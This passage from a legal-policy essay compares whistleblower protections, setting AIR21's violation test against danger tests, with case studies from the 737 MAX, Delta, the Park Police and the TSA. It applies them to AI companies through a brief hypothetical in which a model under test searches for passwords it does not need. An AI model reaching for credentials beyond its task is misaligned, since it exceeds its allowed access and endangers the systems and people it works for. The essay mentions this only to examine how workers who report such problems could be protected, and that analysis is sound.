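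AIR21 has no provision on breaches of foreign law. But an FAA regulation requires anyone who flies within a foreign country to follow that country's flight rules, and anyone who flies over the high seas to follow ICAO's. A breach of a European rule could therefore also breach an FAA rule, and the pilot based his claim on that connection.

An administrative law judge ruled against the pilot in October 2020. The judge thought the pilot had been trying to get the most out of the aircraft and had not believed he was reporting a violation. The judge also found that such a belief would have been unreasonable. The chief operating officer had told the pilot that a letter the company already held was sufficient and that the FAA's inspector agreed. In the judge's view, the missing equipment letter would matter only if the aircraft flew with something out of service.

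In June 2024 the Board reversed part of this decision. The pilot's emails had plainly said that the letters were required, so he clearly believed they were. The Board sent the question of whether that belief was reasonable back to the judge, who had left conflicts in the evidence unresolved and relied in places on his own opinion. On the ADS-B letter, the judge had also considered whether the company required the pilot to break FAA rules, instead of whether the pilot reasonably believed he was reporting a violation. The pilot still had not won six years after he complained to OSHA.

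*Mazenko* is also relevant to concerns that the employer claims to have resolved. The Board did not treat the company's reassurance as decisive, but it did not call it irrelevant. A worker who repeats a concern after a thorough and convincing answer is more likely to lose protection, because fewer people with her training would still share her belief.

The Board is sometimes willing to find the violation in a report that is mainly about something else. In a December 2024 decision, also summarized by the U.S. Department of Labor, it held that a pilot who made logbook entries about the aircraft he was flying had effectively reported earlier pilots for breaking a rule that requires them to report mechanical irregularities. The entries might have looked like routine paperwork on their own, but the Board read them together with his previous complaints, including an email to management about pilots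 who failed to record defects.

A dispute at an air ambulance base shows another limit on AIR21's protection. Water leaks caused mold in the building where pilots and crew had to stay during their shifts, and some became ill. They complained about the mold and also said they might be too sick or tired to fly safely. The employer gave them written warnings. Under OSHA's approach, AIR21 could protect the complaint about flying, because FAA rules forbid crews to fly when they are unfit. The complaint about the building falls under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects reports of workplace hazards. A crew member who had mentioned only the mold would probably have had no AIR21 claim, even if the mold was making her unfit to fly.

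Reporting a hazard to the authorities does not guarantee success either. Svendsen, an air ambulance pilot, reported one on November 3, 2001, and alleged that his employer, Air Methods, fired him for it nine days later. According to the Administrative Review Board, a judge ruled against him in 2003 because he had not shown that protected activity contributed to his dismissal. A worker must also show this connection, even when her report clearly concerned a violation.

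### The broad duties that turn hazards into violations

If every aviation rule were as specific as a tool count, AIR21 would leave many serious hazards out. Several duties are much broader:

- **Airworthiness.** Nobody may operate a civil aircraft that is not airworthy. An airworthy aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.
- **Hazardous conditions.** An airline that knows of conditions that are a hazard to safe operations must restrict or suspend its flights until someone corrects them.
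- **Careless or reckless operation.** Nobody may operate an aircraft so carelessly or recklessly that it endangers another person's life or property.

These duties apply even when the FAA did not foresee the particular problem. Suppose an airline pilot smells something burning in the cockpit during an approach. Mechanics inspect the aircraft overnight and find nothing. The smell returns on the next two flights, and again they find nothing. The manuals have no procedure for an intermittent smell whose source can't be found, and the airline puts the aircraft back on the schedule.

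The pilot first records the smell in the logbook, because airline pilots must record mechanical irregularities. Charter pilots have the same duty under the rule in the 2024 decision. If a manager tells the pilot to stop writing up the smell, she can report that instruction too. OSHA lists instructions not to write up discrepancies among its examples of air safety concerns.

She can then argue that the aircraft is not airworthy because, even if it conforms to its design, a possible electrical fire is a good reason to doubt that it is in a condition for safe operation. That protects both her report and her refusal to fly. If the mechanics later trace the smell to a wrapper in a galley oven, she is still protected, because another pilot with her training could well have suspected a fire.

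The duty to suspend flights helps her colleagues. A dispatcher who has read the log entries can report that the airline knows of a hazard and is still flying the aircraft, without having to diagnose the fault. Both of them can also cite the ban on careless operation if the airline argues that two clean inspections made the aircraft airworthy.

In a case like this, the violation test is close to a danger test, because the rules forbid flying into a known hazard. The pilot must still believe that flying would violate the rules, but this requirement adds little if she already believes that flying would be dangerous. The violation test does exclude a complaint that the airline should buy newer aircraft because they are safer. Safety rules permit some risk, so a worker who only wants less risk than the rules allow has no violation to report.

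The broad duties are most useful when someone is about to fly a particular aircraft, and less useful when an engineer doubts a design that the FAA has already approved. An aircraft built to that design matches what the FAA approved, and the engineer may have no defect, log entry or planned flight to point to.

### The same words at an AI company

Suppose Congress had copied AIR21's violation test for AI workers and replaced "aviation safety" with "AI safety." An engineer testing a model before release sees it search for passwords it does not need for its task. The company investigates and cannot find a cause. The behavior comes back in two later tests, and the company decides to release the model on schedule.

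Like the pilot, she has evidence of a recurring, unexplained problem that might be serious. But no general federal rule imposes duties like those that protected the pilot. None requires her to log the behavior, forbids the company to release a model that is not in a condition for safe use, or requires the company to suspend a release when it learns of a hazard.

Under the Labor Department's generous readings, she would still need to believe that some rule applied. If she knew that none did, her report would probably be unprotected, even if every engineer at the company shared her fear.

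Some AI workers would still benefit. For example, if the company had told a federal agency that the model passed every test, the engineer might be able to report a false statement. But her protection would depend on the company having lied about the hazard, so a company that released the same model and said nothing could fire her with less legal risk.

A reasonable argument for requiring a violation is that a rule gives the worker, the employer and the judge a standard outside their own opinions, and keeps ordinary disagreements over business decisions out of court. Aviation gets much of this benefit while still covering most operational hazards, because its rules include both detailed requirements and broad duties. Federal AI law has too few of either to achieve the same result.

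Congress could keep the violation test and write the missing duties into law. Depending on its wording, the duty of care in the stalled Senate draft might have served the same purpose as the airworthiness rule in aviation. But such a duty regulates how companies build and release their models, which is much more contentious than a ban on firing people who report problems.

A smaller step, modeled on the FAA's treatment of company manuals, could be to tie protection to violations of a company's own safety framework. The largest AI developers already publish these frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to follow their own. The law could then protect an engineer who reported that her company had skipped a test it promised in its framework. It would not protect her for reporting that the framework failed to cover a hazard, and a company could leave its employees with less to report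 by promising less. An airline has less freedom to do this with its manuals, because the FAA has to accept or approve them.

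## What the 737 MAX shows about hazards that break no rule

An engineer who doubts an approved design may have no violation to report under AIR21, and Boeing's 737 MAX shows how dangerous such a design can be. Two of the airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Between the crashes, FAA staff reviewed the software involved and found no violation of the agency's rules.

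Several Boeing employees raised concerns about the 737 MAX before the first crash. AIR21 would have protected some of them better than others, and those closest to the fatal flaw would not have had the strongest claims.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Much of what is known about those concerns comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

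The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

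The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force refueling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

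As first designed for the MAX, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Hours after the program's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

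The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but it found that Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 MAXs, at least $1 million off the price of each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model.

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain logged the warnings but did not mention the cutoff switches, so the next crew did not learn of the step that might have saved them. On October 29, 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false sensor reading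 set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed with 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

### A compliant and unsafe design

In the weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that there had been "no process violation or non-compliance" in its work on MCAS. It was defending four decisions:

- It had removed MCAS from the flight crew's manual.
- It had treated repeated mistaken activations as no worse than a single one.
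- It had not analyzed what would happen if one sensor failed and the other then gave false readings, because it considered this extremely unlikely.
- It had not redone its failure analyses after the 2016 redesign.

FAA staff reached a similar conclusion in a draft report dated February 8, 2019, a month before the second crash. They found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no rule violations.

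The committee concluded that the system was "fundamentally flawed" because a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, said the MAX "was compliant and not safe," according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

The finding of compliance should not carry too much weight. The FAA never finalized the draft, and a separate review by aviation authorities from several countries found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the more powerful MCAS. In a January 2021 agreement that postponed a criminal prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. An employee who reported that the software was dangerous would have had more to prove than one who reported the deception, which was probably a violation.

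### The single sensor and the ten-second test

In December 2015, an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf, asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures." After MCAS counteracted the pilot's adjustments on a June 2016 test flight, a representative again raised the danger of false readings, but colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concern. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," except that a pilot who fought the system could end up badly out of trim, which is much like what happened on both flights that crashed.

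If Boeing had fired one of these engineers before December 2020, when Congress widened AIR21's coverage, the engineer, like any other Boeing employee, would first have had to show that the law applied to Boeing.

He would also have needed a rule that he could reasonably believe the design broke. FAA design standards required any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable. A sensor on the outside of an aircraft is exposed to damage, so an engineer who thought one false reading could cause a crash had good reason to think the design broke this standard. Boeing held that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it in time.

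Boeing had reason to doubt this. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. The MAX's chief project engineer told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know about the test or that MCAS relied on one sensor.

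The committee called it "inexcusable" that Boeing withheld the result but acknowledged that no rule required disclosure. An employee who complained only about the secrecy would therefore have had no obvious violation to report. An employee who knew about both the test and the single sensor would have had a much better claim, because the two facts together suggested that an ordinary sensor failure could bring down the aircraft. This argument is a reconstruction, and it is far easier to make after two crashes than in 2016, when an experienced engineer might have trusted the usual assumption about pilots.

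The engineers also raised their concerns mostly as questions. AIR21 protects an employee who believes she is reporting a violation, but an engineer who asks whether a system is vulnerable may not yet have decided whether it is. Engineers often phrase problems as questions because their job is to find the answers. If a company fired an engineer before anyone answered his question, it could argue that he had not reported anything.

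Congress partly fixed this problem in the 2020 Act, which also requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how a system that moves the flight controls without the pilots' command can fail. If Boeing withheld a similar test result today, an employee could probably report the withholding itself as a violation.

### A safety feature that Boeing rejected

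In 2013, a Boeing engineer suggested giving the MAX synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that can be compared with the speed the sensors measure. Boeing's 787 already had it. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank reported the refusal in an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after both crashes.

The concern about synthetic airspeed fits AIR21 worse than any other raised at Boeing, because FAA rules did not require the feature. The FAA had itself accepted a cost argument when it excused the MAX from having a modern crew alerting system, which had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982. An engineer who reported the missing alerting system would have been reporting something the agency had expressly allowed.

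The 2020 amendments would help an engineer in Ewbank's position only with any part of a complaint that alleged a violation, such as a false statement to the FAA. A danger test might not help with the rest, because earlier 737s had flown for decades without synthetic airspeed, and Boeing could have argued that its absence was a missed improvement rather than a serious hazard.

### Ed Pierson's warnings from the factory

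Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, to ask for a meeting about safety. He wrote that pressure to meet the production schedule was harming quality and that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane.

Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would temporarily halt production if it had safety problems like those at Renton, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production.

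Pierson had a better claim than the engineers because FAA rules on manufacturing are detailed. A manufacturer must maintain its FAA-approved quality system, and each finished aircraft must be airworthy. If Pierson reasonably believed that rushed workers were leaving defects in aircraft or skipping required checks, he was reporting information related to a violation. His warning about the pressure itself was weaker, because FAA rules limit the hours of airline pilots but no similar rule covers assembly workers at an aircraft manufacturer. He would have been safest reporting particular defects and citing fatigue only to explain them.

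Later inspections supported Pierson in part. In February 2020, Boeing disclosed that it had found debris such as rags and tools in the fuel tanks of stored MAX aircraft. It eventually found debris in the tanks and other interior spaces of about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. This was the sort of mistake he had feared, but it doesn't show that factory conditions caused either crash. Both crashes followed from false sensor readings and the design of MCAS.

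The faulty Lion Air sensor was a refurbished part from Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida. After the crash, the FAA revoked the shop's certificate, partly because it had failed for nearly ten years to complete and keep required records. If the shop also worked for an American airline, AIR21 would have protected a clerk there who reported the missing paperwork, even before 2020. It is much less certain that the law would have protected the Boeing engineer who asked what would happen when a sensor failed.

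### The alert that did not work

One problem at Boeing clearly did break a rule. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert, and it had not told the airlines.

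Dan Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, told the committee in July 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that every MAX had to have a working one because Boeing had included it in the approved design. An employee who objected to the deliveries would easily have met the violation test.

The alert might have helped the pilots understand what was happening, but nobody classed it as critical to safety. The law would therefore have protected a report about the alert much more clearly than a report about the software that put both aircraft into their fatal dives.

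When Congress amended AIR21, three months after the committee published its report, it rewrote the whole subsection on protected reports but kept the words "any violation or alleged violation." A Boeing engineer can now bring a claim, but she still has to connect the hazard she reported to a rule.

### Safety management systems

The 2020 Act did make it easier to tie a hazard to a rule. It required the FAA to make aircraft manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding, assessing and controlling hazards. Airlines already had to have them under a 2015 rule, with a deadline of March 2018. The FAA's rule for manufacturers took effect on May 28, 2024, and existing manufacturers must have their systems in operation by May 28, 2027.

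The company must look for hazards when it introduces or changes a system. It must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, put controls in place and then check that they work. It must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards, and tell other companies about hazards those companies could address.

These duties require a company to consider how many sensors a system needs, but do not specify the number. Suppose that in 2028 a manufacturer more than quadruples the power of its flight-control software, as Boeing did in 2016, and does not repeat its safety analysis. In 2019, FAA staff saw no violation in that omission. Under the new rule, an engineer could report that the company had changed a system without assessing the hazards. She would need to show only that she reasonably believed the company had skipped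 a required step, even if she could not show that the software was dangerous.

The duty also suits how engineers raise concerns. An engineer who asks whether anyone has analyzed a sensor failure, and learns that nobody has, can report a possible violation before she has an opinion on what the analysis would show.

The rule does not require most parts suppliers to have a system of their own, because it applies mainly to companies that hold both the design and production certificates for the same aircraft, engine or propeller. An engineer at a supplier would have to base her report on the manufacturer's process, which she may know little about.

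Boeing already had safety management systems when the committee investigated it, and told the committee it was strengthening them. But until the 2027 deadline, an employee who reports that a manufacturer ignored its voluntary process has a weaker argument, because she would have to say that the FAA's acceptance of the process had made it an FAA "standard," much as acceptance can for an airline's manuals.

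### Petitt v. Delta Air Lines

A case against Delta Air Lines shows what can happen to a report about a safety management system. On January 28, 2016, Karlene Petitt, a Delta first officer with a doctorate in aviation safety, gave a 43-page report on the airline's safety culture to Steven Dickson and Jim Graham, two executives in charge of flight operations. The report covered pilot fatigue, pilot training, training records and the safety management system, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020).

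In early March, a Delta equal opportunity manager interviewed Petitt for three hours and then contacted the company's legal department. On March 17, seven weeks after receiving the report, Graham referred Petitt for a mental health evaluation under a procedure in the pilots' union contract. Delta stopped her from flying. The doctor who recommended a psychiatric examination had never been in contact with her. In late April, while she was still grounded, Delta had her present a version of her report to managers in flight operations and corporate safety.

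A psychiatrist hired by Delta diagnosed the pilot with bipolar disorder (Negroni, 2022, *Delta Pilots ‘Need to Know’ Judge Says*). Doctors at the Mayo Clinic found no mental impairment, a neutral examiner agreed that she was fit to fly, and in August 2017 the FAA confirmed that she could keep her medical certificate. Delta restored her flight status after 21 months, according to the National Law Review.

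Petitt had complained to OSHA in June 2016. OSHA investigated for two years, then dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence. She asked for a hearing before an administrative law judge, Scott Morris, who ruled in her favor in December 2020. He held that the psychiatric referral was an adverse action, even though Delta never fired her, because it put her career at risk and stigmatized her among other pilots.

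AVweb's *Tribunal Rules Delta ‘Retaliated’ Against Pilot For Safety Report* reports that Judge Morris awarded Petitt $500,000 and ordered Delta to publish the decision. Delta denied retaliating and said it would appeal. In June 2022, Morris gave the airline 30 days to notify its 13,000 pilots of the ruling. That October, more than six years after Petitt first complained, he approved a settlement, which Flying's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports was for $500,000.

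Before the hearing, Delta agreed not to dispute that Petitt's report was protected, and the judge accepted the agreement. He therefore never had to decide whether a flaw in a safety management system amounts to a violation, and the case is not a ruling that AIR21 protects complaints about such systems. Delta's concession covered the report as a whole, and FAA rules on fatigue and training might have been enough to protect it. When Petitt wrote it, airlines still had two years to finish setting up their safety management systems.

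Delta's concession is still useful evidence, because the company contested most of the case for years and its lawyers evidently did not think this point worth disputing. A future employer could dispute it, particularly if an employee's only complaint was that a hazard assessment was poor.

The case is less encouraging about safety management systems themselves, which depend on employees reporting problems to managers. Here, the manager who received the report sent the employee who wrote it to a psychiatrist. Dickson, the more senior of the two executives, became head of the FAA in 2019 and led the agency during the later MAX investigations. Morris found his testimony "less than credible," according to AviationPros' *Labor Dept. Judge Rules Delta Retaliated Against Whistleblower Pilot*.

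### Accepted risks and ignored warnings

A company can complete every step of a safety process and still accept a bad risk. Boeing could have done a new hazard assessment in 2016, assumed that pilots would react in four seconds, and rated MCAS acceptable. An engineer who disagreed would have had trouble calling this a violation unless she could show that Boeing had left out evidence, such as the simulator test. If Boeing had considered the test and dismissed it as unrepresentative, her objection would have been only a difference of opinion.

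The FAA made a decision of this kind itself. In December 2018, it used a formal risk method to estimate that, if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft. This had some logic, because the estimate covered decades and the FAA expected a repair much sooner, but the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

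Retaliation law could not have changed that decision, because the FAA already had the information. AIR21 also does not require employers to act on employees' safety concerns. Boeing could have listened to Pierson and then sped up production without violating the law, as long as it did not retaliate against him. The Labor Department notifies the FAA of a safety allegation only when a worker files a retaliation complaint, so the FAA gets no such notice when a company ignores its employees without punishing them.

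Fear played some part at Boeing. In a 2016 company survey of authorized representatives, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A law that protected them reliably might have led one of the four who knew about the simulator test to call the FAA.

A later survey of the FAA's own safety staff suggests that doubt about whether the agency would act was a larger obstacle to reporting than fear. Nearly half of respondents believed that the agency would not address the concerns they raised, while about a third gave fear of retribution as one reason that employees don't report safety issues.

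## Laws that protect reports of danger without a violation

Congress kept AIR21's violation test after the 737 MAX crashes, but other American whistleblower laws had long included a danger test. Federal employees have had one since 1978, and the railroad industry's current version dates from 2007. New York and Illinois have since adopted danger tests for private employees in almost every industry.

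A danger test would have helped some of Boeing's engineers, because they could have reported a hazard without first finding a rule against it. It helps less when someone warns of a disaster that may be years away, because judges have often dismissed such warnings as speculation.

### Federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian federal employees, though not those of the FBI, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies. Like AIR21, it protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation, but the violation can be of any law, rule or regulation. Unlike AIR21, it also protects her if she reasonably believes her information shows "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety."

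An agency cannot defeat a claim just by calling the hazard a policy choice. The definition of a disclosure in *5 U.S.C. § 2302* excludes complaints about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision creates a substantial and specific danger.

The danger wording comes from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. A Senate committee explained it with two examples, which appear in *Herman v. Dep't of Just.* (1999), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has decided most of the leading cases. The law would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was not doing enough for the environment. The committee did not say that the reactor had to be close to failing.

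Richard Herman, the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp in Florida, lost his case because of this distinction. The camp had no suicide watch room and relied on an informal agreement to use one at a nearby Air Force hospital. In July 1997 Herman urged the camp to put the agreement in writing or build its own room, and in September the prison system reassigned him. The Federal Circuit ruled against him because the hospital room was available and he had not claimed that anything was wrong with it. He himself said the danger would arise only if somebody "dropped the ball." His case would have been stronger if the hospital had ever turned away a suicidal inmate.

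The same wording has applied to some private-sector workers. The Department of Energy had a rule, described in its *Matter of Janet K. Benson*, that barred its contractors from punishing employees for disclosing what they believed in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger.

### Chambers v. Department of the Interior

Teresa Chambers was the chief of the U.S. Park Police, which patrols the monuments, parks and parkways around Washington. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional aide that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the *Post* published its article and fired her the following July.

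The Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals, at first ruled that she had merely disagreed with a policy on which reasonable people could differ. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test, because it belonged to claims of gross mismanagement. For dangers, the court listed three factors:

- how likely the harm is
- how soon it may occur
- how serious the consequences would be

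The first two concern whether a danger is specific, and the third concerns whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

The Federal Circuit applied these factors two years later in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). It held that the law protected one of her statements to the *Post*, about traffic accidents, but not another, about her budget request. The Merit Systems Protection Board then considered most of her other statements in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011).

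| What Chambers said | Protected? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four | Yes | The harm had already happened, and she identified its cause |
| Drug dealers were taking over smaller parks after officers moved to the monuments | Yes | The harm had already happened |
| Officers were ignoring drunk drivers because an arrest would take two of them off the road | Yes | The danger already existed, and she identified its cause |
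| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No | She gave no example of a safety problem that this had caused |
| Understaffing would "almost surely" lead to a death or the loss of a monument | No | It was a prediction with nothing to support it |
| She had asked for $8 million more for the next year | No | The figure did not itself reveal a danger |

Chambers did not have to prove that understaffing caused the accidents. The Federal Circuit asked whether a disinterested observer who knew what she knew could reasonably reach her conclusion, and it counted her expertise in public safety in her favor. An AI company's safety researchers could benefit from the same reasoning.

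Chambers's vaguer remarks gained protection when she backed them up. The Merit Systems Protection Board protected her statement "There's not enough of us to go around" because it summarized her point about drug dealing in the parks, though it probably would have failed alone. The board also accepted that staffing could fall so low that a prediction of harm would be reasonable, but Chambers had said nothing to show that it had fallen that far.

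The complaint about long shifts shows that a danger test does not cover everything a violation test does. Under AIR21, a pilot who says she is too tired to fly safely can rely on the FAA's fatigue rules and does not need to cite an accident or a near miss. AIR21 also protects a mechanic who reports a missing signature, which would rarely put anyone in substantial danger. The federal employees' law avoids this problem by including both tests.

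### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

Most of the successful disclosures in *Chambers* concerned something that had already gone wrong, but the law does not require an injury. The Federal Circuit cited a case in which the board protected a complaint by a designer of Army body armor. He had complained that the mines soldiers would face were much more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armor could be killed or maimed.

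Another employee, at an agency that transported nuclear weapons, objected to a plan to make people without the right education and experience responsible for safety. She won a preliminary ruling that her allegations were detailed enough for her case to go forward.

The Merit Systems Protection Board took a similar view of a doctor's complaint about hospital security. The doctor listed specific weaknesses and linked them to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened medical staff. The board held that the risk of injury was serious enough to count as a substantial danger.

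In each of these cases the employee could point to a particular weakness and explain how it might hurt someone. Herman could do this only by assuming that an arrangement would fail, when he had not shown that it was failing. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how much evidence the employee has when she speaks up, and someone who notices a problem early usually has less.

### What the Supreme Court decided in MacLean

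The best-known case involving the danger wording did not decide what counts as a danger. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals, the armed officers who guard passenger flights, on a possible al-Qaeda hijacking plot. A few days later it sent them a text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August.

According to the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), a marshal named Robert MacLean asked why, and a supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done, and then told an MSNBC reporter. The TSA reversed its decision within 24 hours of the story. It later learned that MacLean was the source and fired him in April 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information.

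The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law." TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, and the government argued that a regulation counted as "law." All nine Supreme Court justices rejected this argument. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence, so "law" by itself had to mean something narrower. Otherwise an agency could escape the act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Court also held, by seven votes to two, that the statute authorizing the TSA's regulations did not itself prohibit the disclosure, because it left the agency to decide what to keep secret.

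The Court did not decide whether canceling the missions was a substantial and specific danger. The lower court had already sent the case back for a decision on whether MacLean met the act's other requirements, and the justices left that order in place. MacLean also did not need to rely on danger alone, because he believed that the cancellations violated a federal law requiring marshals on flights that presented high security risks.

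If the question had come up, he would have had a good argument under the *Chambers* factors. The government had itself warned that an attack could come by the end of the summer, and he knew which flights would lose their marshals. Without that warning, his disclosure would have been closer to Chambers's fear for the monuments.

### Railroad workers

The railroad statute, 49 U.S.C. 20109, is the closest model for a private industry with serious safety risks. Its present form dates from a 2007 law that put OSHA in charge of retaliation complaints, according to the rail workers' union BMWED (2023). Congress also protected public transit workers that year.

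Like the federal employees' law, the Federal Railroad Safety Act protects both reports of violations and reports of danger. It covers information about conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" violates a federal rule on railroad safety or security (*49 U.S.C. § 20109*). It also forbids a railroad to punish an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition" (OSHA, *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*).

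Suppose a track worker notices that a new stack of shipping containers hides approaching trains from drivers at a road crossing. The railroad statute protects her if she reports the containers, while a test copied from AIR21 would protect her only if she believed they broke a rule. The railroad statute also does not require her to show that the danger is "substantial and specific," or that it threatens the public as well as her coworkers.

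The two parts also set different standards for her belief. "Reasonably believes" requires a belief that other people with her training could share, while "in good faith" suggests that an honest belief is enough. A railroad could reply that the statute protects reports of a hazardous condition, so a reasonable person would have to consider the condition hazardous.

In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2021), the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont sided with the worker on this question. A train conductor had complained that supervisors were pressing him to make false entries in work records, and that the stress was distracting him from working safely. The railroad later fired him. The court held that he needed only an honest belief that he was reporting a hazard, and that a hazardous condition did not have to be physical. This is much more generous than the board's approach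 to the Park Police officers' long shifts. The board thought the shifts might cause fatigue and distraction, but would not protect a report about them without an example.

The railroad statute is stricter about refusing to work than about reporting a hazard. Under the U.S. Code, to justify a refusal, the hazard must present "an imminent danger of death or serious injury," and there must be too little time to remove it without the refusal. The employee must also tell the railroad first if possible. This makes sense because a refusal can stop a train, whereas a report only conveys information. Congress included an imminence requirement for refusals and did not apply it to reports.

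### Private employees in New York and Illinois

State law already protects some private employees outside the railroads who report dangers that violate no law. Since January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected a worker who reports an employer's practice that she reasonably believes violates the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." Before then, the practice had to actually violate the law and also create such a danger.

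Illinois made a similar change to its Whistleblower Act, effective January 1, 2025. The act now protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. As in the railroad statute, the wording suggests that an honest belief is enough.

Neither law is limited to AI, but both cover AI companies. The 2024 Right to Warn letter criticized ordinary whistleblower protections for focusing on illegal activity. That criticism was therefore already out of date for New York, though still accurate for California, where most leading developers have their headquarters.

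Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that releases a model its own evaluators think could carry out crippling cyberattacks, then fires the employee who reports it to the government. If she worked in New York, she could argue that an attack on critical infrastructure would endanger public safety, and she would not need to identify a law the company had broken. The tens of millions of dollars in expected damage would help her case less, because a financial loss is not in itself a danger to health or safety.

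### Certainty and early warning

Employers have some reason to prefer a violation test. They can look up the rules that apply to them and train managers to recognize a report that someone has broken one. Whether a danger is substantial is partly a matter of judgment, and *Chambers* shows how long people can disagree about it. In 2009, one of the board's two members thought the law protected several of Chambers's statements, and the other thought it protected none. She did not win until January 2011, when a board with two new members ordered the department to cancel her removal, more than six years after it had fired her.

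Violation tests can be unpredictable too. *Mazenko* involved years of litigation over a pilot's letters of authorization. But the judges in that case had rules to interpret, while someone deciding whether to report a danger may have only earlier cases about parks and prisons as a guide.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection. In *MacLean*, the government argued that protecting MacLean would make the secrecy of security information depend on the "idiosyncratic judgment" of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know why the agency had made a decision. The Supreme Court called these concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling left decisions about critical information "to the whims of individual employees."

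AI companies can make the same argument. An engineer may see an alarming test result without knowing that another team has fixed the problem, and the report she sends out may contain valuable secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who support a danger test, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take trade secrets to a competitor.

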